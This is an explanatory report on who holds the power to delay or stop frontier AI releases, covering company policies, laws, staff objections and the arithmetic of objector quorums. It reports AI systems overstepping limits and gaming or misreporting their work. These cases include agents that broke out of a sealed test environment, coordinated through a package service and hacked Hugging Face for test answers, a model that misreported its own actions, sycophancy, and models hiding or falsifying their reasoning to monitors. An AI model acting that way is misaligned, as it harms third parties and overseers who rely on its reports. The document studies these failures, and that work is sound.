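The campaign is a committed critic, and it infers the lack of staff from the absence of announcements. It concedes that much of the relevant information is private. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the committee's rights, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as matters of "safety and security". The overlap between the boards is easier to establish and more worrying. A few part-time directors without staff would have to rely on the company for nearly everything they knew about a model. It is still unclear whether anyone told the committee about the containment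 failures that preceded the Hugging Face break-in.

### How OpenAI delayed Astra

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had a Critical level of hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploit them without human help. The next day OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

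Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing the release of one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay.

Under the Preparedness Framework, once a model is Critical, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Instead, OpenAI let Astra training and tests continue where they met the new requirements and kept a significant number of other jobs on hold. It could reasonably answer that in August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level. But it had said it would update the framework before any model reached that level, and it had not done so. Not For Private Gain complained that the company was therefore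 improvising safeguards at the moment it needed them.

By 1 September OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model and had restarted its largest training run. It also decided the new safeguards were sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In one test, based on the Hugging Face incident, researchers set very hard hacking tasks and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56 per cent of trials, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol.

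These are large improvements, although OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what result was good enough. It released the model that month as GPT-6 Astra.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows who ordered the slowdown or who ended it. The announcements of 7 August and 1 September attribute the decisions to "we" and don't name a person, the advisory group or the committee. The framework assigns release decisions to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate, so one of them probably approved both steps. The slowdown was triggered by a test result that crossed a threshold OpenAI had defined in advance, much as Chevron's protocol now requires a shutdown for certain leaks. There is no public sign that an employee's objection started it.

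### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it said it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model had given inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

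These faults resemble the one the engineer found. They are not among the framework's three tracked capabilities, so OpenAI applied a wider standard than it had published. Jain explained the decision to the press, but OpenAI did not say who had made it, or whether Jain could have stopped the release if Altman had wanted to go ahead.

Stopping was also much easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a company with nothing else to sell. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI had added two more models to the same family the week before, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

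On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Under such a rule, work could stop because the developer had not made this argument, and objectors would not need to prove danger as Thiokol's engineers had to in 1986. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now, and the proposal covers training rather than release.

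### Anthropic's sign-off and its trust

Anthropic governs severe risks through its Responsible Scaling Policy. Two people sign off under it: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. Staff can anonymously report suspected breaches, but, as at OpenAI, a report does not delay a release.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic withdrew that commitment, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. It kept a narrower commitment to delay, which applies only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

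Anthropic's argument is serious, but the change makes a reasoned objection less likely to succeed. Under the old policy, an employee could argue that a model had crossed the line, that the safeguards were missing, and that Anthropic's own rule required the company to stop. Now the employee must also persuade executives that the company is in a position to wait. The executives know more about that question than the employee does, and they have a financial interest in the answer.

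Anthropic can still choose to slow down, but a voluntary delay helps only as long as the people who chose it still want it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident.

The company also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to hold company shares directly. The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and the board can overrule or replace the chief executive. The trust itself cannot halt a release. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to act or elect new ones, which would take far too long to stop a launch planned for the next morning. Any influence they have comes earlier, because a chief executive who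 expects the board to object may decide not to propose the release.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other four companies have published less about who decides. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for any model that reaches one of its critical capability levels, and the company releases the model only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. On paper, this body has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because release depends on its approval. An earlier version of the framework named several councils that might fill this role. Google has not published their voting rules or said who can overrule them.

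Under Meta's 2025 framework, the company would keep a model it rated high risk inside the company until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a model it rated critical. Senior decision-makers reviewed the researchers' assessments and decided the rating. A mistaken rating is especially serious at Meta because the company has often published its models' weights, and nobody can recall a model after that.

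At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, decide whether to release a system. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and the company forbids retaliation against them. xAI, now part of SpaceX, assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, such as weapons or loss of control, but its framework does not give them a veto over a release. The company may also shut a system down temporarily in an emergency. Its policy for employees focuses on their freedom to tell the government about imminent threats.

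The table sorts these powers by their effect on a release.

| Company | Person or body | Role | Kind of power | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Advisory | Chief executive or delegate |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | Decides | Blocking | Safety and Security Committee, or the board |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Can require safeguards or halt a release | Blocking | Nobody named |
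| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Sign off | Blocking | Board |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most directors | Indirect | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind | Internal governance body | Approves the safety case | Blocking | Not published |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers | Decide | Blocking | Not published |
| Microsoft | Responsible executives or delegates | Decide | Blocking | Not published |
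| xAI | Risk owners | Manage assigned risks | Unclear | Not published |
| All six | Other employees | Can report a concern | Advisory | Those who decide |

No company in the table has published a rule that lets someone who cannot block a release delay it. At all of them, an employee with doubts has to convince someone who can block the release, because nobody else can order a three-day hold while colleagues investigate. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts applies only to training and testing.

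### What outside assessors can do

In November 2026 four research groups agreed to work inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* outlines the terms. Depending on the assessment, the groups can examine unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

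Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

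All four intend to publish findings, within limits. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. It cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

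This last rule makes it less likely that one employee's misunderstanding becomes a public accusation, but it also restricts the kind of evidence an objector is most likely to have. If the engineer told Apollo about the three bad trials, Apollo could not publish the results until OpenAI confirmed them or Apollo had its own access to them.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI can approve members of some of the assessment teams and choose which employees they interview, although Altman promised in September that assessors would have access like an employee's. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms the article cites come from OpenAI and the assessors. thezvi agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to let them in voluntarily.

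Anthropic has given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto a report. This arrangement gives METR a better chance of finding what Anthropic has missed.

Assessors at both companies can inspect, report and publish, but they cannot hold a release. Their findings may persuade or embarrass the executives, but they may also arrive too late, because OpenAI could release a model well before a four-month study of it was complete.

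### Laws that protect people who report a danger

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists.

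Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation. This is close to a right to an answer, so it is the nearest thing to a formal objection in the American state laws on frontier AI. But a monthly update comes too late for someone who objects the afternoon before a launch. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so a customer's missing backup logs would not usually qualify.

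Kwon and Casper found that New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. Existing federal law protects staff of listed companies who report securities fraud. It could cover an engineer who revealed that executives had lied to investors about a model's safety, but not one who simply thought the model was dangerous.

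The European Union's general whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also agree to tell staff about their whistleblowing policy and not to retaliate against whistleblowers.

None of these protections delays the release itself.

### Laws that can affect a release

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that doesn't follow its framework can therefore break the law, but companies still write the frameworks themselves. To comply with SB 53 and the EU code, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under it, the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds measures that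 reduce the risk enough.

Not For Private Gain calls this second document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it omits the commitment to stop developing Critical models and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice. Both criticisms are fair, and they matter because OpenAI risks penalties under SB 53 for breaking the second document. However, the second document is not weaker in every way, since it also covers much smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for who approves a release.

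New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that removed the ban. From January 2027 the law will instead require safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, will add annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can expose a company that ignored its own release rules, but does not approve releases.

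State officials can also sue after something has gone wrong. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had lost control of its models in 80 incidents and put rapid development ahead of safety, ITPro reports. A lawsuit may change how a company behaves in future, but it comes long after the decision an employee might have wanted to stop.

The European Union has the clearest legal power to intervene. Since August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission to order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Companies do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so it will usually act after a model has reached customers, which would be too late to recall published weights. Signatories to the EU's code also agree not to put a model on the market if the systemic risks are unacceptable. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the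 safety chapter, but the AI Act binds all of these companies.

The US federal government has so far relied mostly on persuasion. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and have access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Members of Congress have been working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*).

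Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards under which companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to cross a set capability level. InfoCom reports that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce those limits and what part governments might play.

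## What has happened when AI staff objected?

None of the leading AI companies lets an ordinary employee put a release on hold, so staff who wanted to stop something have had to find other ways to object. Some wrote their objection into a review document, and others signed open letters, resigned or talked to reporters.

The publicly known cases are a poor sample of staff objections. When a company listens to a worried tester and delays a model, the tester has nothing to complain about and the company has little reason to announce it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee twice requested a delay, but the public learned this only because the committee's chair testified in a lawsuit. Some failed objections stay hidden too. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept staff from voicing concerns publicly, TIME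 reported. They asked for an anonymous way to reach directors and regulators. The public cases are not enough to calculate how often objections succeed, but some are detailed enough to show where an objection stalled.

### Google's reviewers and Bard

In March 2023 two Google employees whose job was to review the company's AI products tried to stop the launch of Bard, its competitor to ChatGPT. They believed Bard would produce false and dangerous statements, and said so in a risk assessment that went to the director of their team.

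The New York Times reported the next month that the director had removed the reviewers' recommendation and played down the risks. The director replied that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment. She also said she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added risks the reviewers had missed. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March. It said it had made the launch a limited experiment because of these debates.

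Even by the director's account, the reviewers had no authority to reject the release. They could list dangers, but someone else would judge their significance. Their objection got no further than the next level of management, as happened to the Thiokol engineers in 1986. NASA's current rule, which sends both positions to senior managers in a joint memo, would have made it harder to remove the reviewers' recommendation.

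### The test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve major launches of their technology. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had just left OpenAI, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine, which used an early form of GPT-4, in India in 2022 without the board's approval. He said the board did nothing to prevent a wider launch when it found out.

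Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

Kokotajlo objected about a year and a half too late to affect the test, and he was repeating what others had told him. The board members who could have objected in time apparently did not know there was anything to object to, and a veto over releases works only if teams have to ask before starting a release.

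### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The biggest staff objection in OpenAI's history was against the board meant to keep the company safe. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days about 95 per cent of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the directors reinstate him and resign. The signatories complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations, and threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs.

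The letter had no formal force, but OpenAI could hardly operate without its employees. Altman was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the letter.

People still disagree about whether the board was right. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* describes reports that directors believed Altman had misled them, including about what one director had said of another. An investigation later found that his conduct "did not mandate removal", although the Washington Post reported that the investigation gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. The signatories' motives are also uncertain. Many evidently trusted Altman more than the board, but many also expected to sell shares soon, at a price that the crisis put at risk.

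Several people known for their concern about safety appear not to have signed. According to Transformer, they included Kokotajlo, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on controlling very powerful AI. Leike did call for the board to resign. By mid-May 2024 all four had left OpenAI. Staff can clearly overpower a board when nearly all of them act together, but they are most likely to unite over a threat to everyone's job, and a fault in a model is seldom such a threat.

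### The update that felt wrong

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's expert testers tried an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they could not quantify the problem. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users who received the update in trials seemed to like it. The checks OpenAI required before a launch did not include a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

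OpenAI based its decision on the numbers and finished rolling out the update on 25 April. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April and later called the launch "the wrong call".

Hardly anyone disputes this account, but OpenAI is the only source for the testers' part in it. The company did not say how many testers were uneasy or whether any asked for a delay.

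Afterwards OpenAI changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's honesty, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also said it would build tests for sycophancy, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and give more weight to testers who talk to a model.

OpenAI's promise sets a lower standard of proof than almost any other in technical work, because a feeling can count. An Apache programmer cannot veto code without a technical reason, and Roger Boisjoly's warning of a move "away from goodness" was not enough for NASA. OpenAI acted as the promise would require when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, partly because the model had misreported its own actions. But the promise binds only the people who already decide whether to release a model.

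### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

There is no public record of anyone formally objecting before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff had warnings, and considered stopping at least once.

The models were running as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, in May agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages. By 26 May, some had used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden internet access.

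On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged an agent probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test "was not required".

A week later the agents sent so much traffic through the service that it crashed. Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The staff shut it down, rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, looking for answers to the test. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

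The California Attorney General argues in *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI ignored or missed the signs. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. The company concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

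The outside investigation does not settle whether the June advice was reasonable. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### What a stop rule could have changed

On 27 June the responders found that their alert was true. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts, they should have paused the test then, two weeks before the break-in. They might still have rated the alert too low for the rule to apply, because the people on call evidently did not think it was very serious.

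A pause alone might not have been enough, though. OpenAI took the package service offline in July, and the hacking tests resumed two days later. It had closed the holes it knew about, but agents then found another. It had not dealt with the more worrying discovery that agents meant to work separately were cooperating to get out. The responders had identified the message board in June, but in July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not grasp its significance.

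A rule about restarting, like the one for American oil rigs, would therefore have been more useful. If someone at OpenAI had been required to explain in writing why the agents would not escape again, they would have had to ask why the agents escaped the first time. That might have delayed the company's testing by weeks.

OpenAI says it will specify who can pause activity after a misalignment incident and who can approve resuming it. It is also working on a system that alerts staff and automatically ends the test if they do not respond quickly.

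### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatories later passed 1,300. Their main worry was that AI systems might start designing their own successors faster than people could understand or control them.

The signatories asked the US government, not their employers, to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that they did not ask any company to slow down then. Other news reports overstated the statement by describing it as a call for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

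The companies did not resist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signing was easy for them because the statement did not affect any model they were about to release. Their signatures were still useful, since an employee who later argues for slowing down can point out that a leader of the company has already agreed that the world needs a way to do it.

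### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a long social media post explaining why, he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but had talked themselves into racing because they believed any rival who won would be less responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He urged other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

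Many colleagues agreed with him. The Irish Times quotes one who wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing models, wrote publicly that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

That week Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On the Saturday Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly. It is hard to say how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and the Hugging Face break-in had frightened people throughout the industry, but Coxon probably made it harder for executives to stay quiet.

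Resigning gave him no way to stop any particular model. That week, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Both companies were preparing to go public, and people with knowledge of the matter told the newspaper that the companies feared that an agreement to pause would break competition law.

Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, used the moment to announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She suggested that people thinking of leaving also ask how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

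### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had stayed and argued: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They objected more to how OpenAI built and monitored its models than to any single release.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people can read for signs of trouble. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to develop designs that would prevent this. By August he and others had written a proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak was the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and he says he warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Wang thought AI development was moving too fast and had coined the term "pacing".

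According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times, OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after The Information, a technology news site, reported on 1 September that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI's security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on METR's investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

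OpenAI says its investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune there was a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI told NPR that the violations went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. It had not approved the use of Signal, but said this was not the only reason for the dismissals. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said the breach of trust was greater than the researchers had admitted. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and said it had valued the trio's willingness to challenge ideas. It has not said what information they mishandled, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

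The three researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and never received a written explanation for their dismissals. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, implying that he had leaked secrets. He says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. The three also wrote that they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

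Wang says the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had once given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she says she had asked it to remove that access nearly a year earlier. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem. All three, and Greenblatt, deny being the source for The Information.

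Outsiders cannot tell who is right. AI companies have good reason to protect their designs, and Anthropic told its own staff not to share model architectures with METR. But OpenAI has asked everyone to trust an investigation whose findings it will not describe. The researchers say it will not describe them even to the people it dismissed.

The same difficulty arose earlier, in 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner after he had sent board members a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI's main official reason was that he had shared a planning document with outside researchers. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, he says OpenAI told him the memo was why he was being dismissed and not just warned. OpenAI has said his concerns did not lead to his departure. People who work on AI safety handle secrets every day, so a company that wants to dismiss one of them can probably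 find a breach. This also makes it hard for a company with an honest reason to prove it.

The dismissals may also affect people who were not involved. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees asking for clear rules on working with outside groups, so that nobody would have to guess what was allowed. They also asked the company to keep its models' reasoning readable and to proceed with its plans for outside assessors. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. It let in METR and three other groups the next month, so the researchers' fear that it would use their dismissal to keep outsiders out has not come true. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty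 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

### The staff who spoke to Axios

In November 2026, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profits first.

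These people spoke anonymously to a reporter, so nobody had to answer them by a deadline or explain a decision to go ahead. Readers also can't tell how many staff share their views. A source familiar with a debate may not be an employee, and the sources disagreed about whether the problems were fixable or their companies should stop training new models.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and noted that it had delayed training before.

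One idea under discussion was to keep the most capable models inside the companies and sell only products built with them. That would satisfy an employee whose only objection was to public release, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. If staff could block a release but had no say over internal use, a successful objection might leave a dangerous model running where fewer outsiders could see it.

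## How many objectors, and how much evidence, should it take to stop a release?

A company that let its staff stop a release would have to decide how many objections to require. If one were enough, a single mistaken person could hold up a safe model, but if it took ten, a danger that only three people noticed would reach the public. Simple probability shows how steep this trade-off is, although the result changes a good deal when people share evidence or fear for their jobs.

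### One objector or three

Suppose that any one of n people can stop a release, and that each has a probability q of objecting to a safe one. If they judge independently, the probability that nobody objects to a safe release is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one person stops it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If any one of 100 people can stop a release, and each independently objects to 1 per cent of safe releases by mistake, the probability that nobody objects to a given safe release is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The company would therefore stop about 63 per cent of its safe releases, even if all 100 people were careful and well-meaning.

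By the same arithmetic, a large group is very likely to catch a danger that each member would probably miss. If each person has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a real problem, the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. A one-person veto would therefore stop 99.4 per cent of dangerous releases.

If the company requires three objectors, the chance that a release is stopped is 100 per cent minus the combined chances of getting none, one or two. For a safe release those chances are 36.6, 37.0 and 18.5 per cent, so the chance of stopping it is about 8 per cent. The table gives the results for other numbers of objectors.

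| Objectors required | Safe releases stopped | Dangerous releases stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 3 | 8% | 88% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 56% |

Requiring three objectors instead of one to stop a release removes most of the false alarms and lets through another 11 of every hundred dangerous releases. Requiring five instead of three saves fewer than eight more of every hundred safe releases, but lets through another 32 of every hundred dangerous ones.

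Three is a sensible number only for a group of about this size. Among 1,000 people with the same error rates, a safe release would attract ten false alarms on average, so a three-objector rule would stop nearly everything. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, show that a large group should instead set its quorum as a share of its members, between the rate of false alarms and the rate of correct ones, which here are 1 and 5 per cent. Requiring 30 objectors out of 1,000 would stop fewer than one safe release in a million and more than 99 per cent of the dangerous ones.

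Real experts can show the same pattern. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* found that pooling radiologists' judgements both increased correct detections and reduced false alarms. Most of the gain came from the first nine radiologists.

### What economists found about yes and no

In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), the economists Sah and Stiglitz compared ways of approving projects when everyone wants the same thing but anyone can be wrong. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one approval is enough. A committee lies between the two and requires a fixed number of approvals.

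Suppose three reviewers each approve 90 per cent of good projects and 20 per cent of bad ones. If one approval is enough, 99.9 per cent of the good projects go ahead, but so do 49 per cent of the bad ones. If all three must approve, only 0.8 per cent of the bad projects go ahead, but the reviewers also reject 27 per cent of the good ones. Requiring two approvals lets through 97 per cent of the good projects and 10 per cent of the bad. A company where any one person can veto a project is a hierarchy in this sense, even if it feels informal, because everyone must agree.

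Sah and Stiglitz proved that a committee should require more approvals when more of the projects it sees are bad, or when the bad ones do more damage. For an AI company, this means fewer objectors should be enough to stop a release as models become more dangerous. They also found that a bigger committee should require more approvals, but that the requirement should grow by less than the number of new members, so the number of objectors needed to block a project also rises.

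Their model lets each member report only yes or no because it assumes that sharing everything members know would take too much effort. That suits a committee with hundreds of projects to review better than it suits a company deciding on a frontier release, since the company makes only a few of those a year and has time to read written objections.

### Shared evidence and pressure

All of these sums assume that people make mistakes independently, but staff at an AI company read the same test reports, sit in the same meetings and ask the same colleagues what they think.

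If the 100 people work in 20 teams of five, and the members of each team share everything and always reach the same view, the company has 20 independent opinions instead of 100. A one-person veto then stops 18 per cent of safe releases and 64 per cent of dangerous ones. Requiring three people to object changes neither figure, because any team that objects supplies five objectors. The three-objector rule stops more safe releases and fewer dangerous ones than it would with 100 independent people.

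The company might respond by requiring objections from three different teams. That rule would stop almost no safe releases, but it would catch fewer than 8 per cent of the dangerous ones. Asking where each objection came from would work better. An engineer's result is no stronger when three people pass it on, but it is much stronger when one colleague reproduces it on a different file system.

Pressure to keep quiet weakens a three-objector rule more than a one-person veto. Suppose four out of every five people who would have objected stay silent, so that each person's chance of reporting a real danger falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. A one-person veto still catches 63 per cent of dangers, but the three-objector rule catches only 8 per cent, because three people must both notice the danger and be willing to report it. False alarms under that rule also become rare, at about one safe release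 in a thousand. Executives who saw so few stops might conclude that the rule was working well.

People's agreement is weak evidence when they are afraid to disagree. *When Consensus Acquits* analyses this problem through the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which by tradition acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. If someone may have gained control of the judges, an honest unanimous verdict is hard to tell from a corrupted one, but a dissent shows that at least one judge felt free to disagree. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone objected to launching Challenger, Thiokol's engineers said nothing, and their silence was very weak evidence that they agreed.

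### How the power to block changes people's judgement

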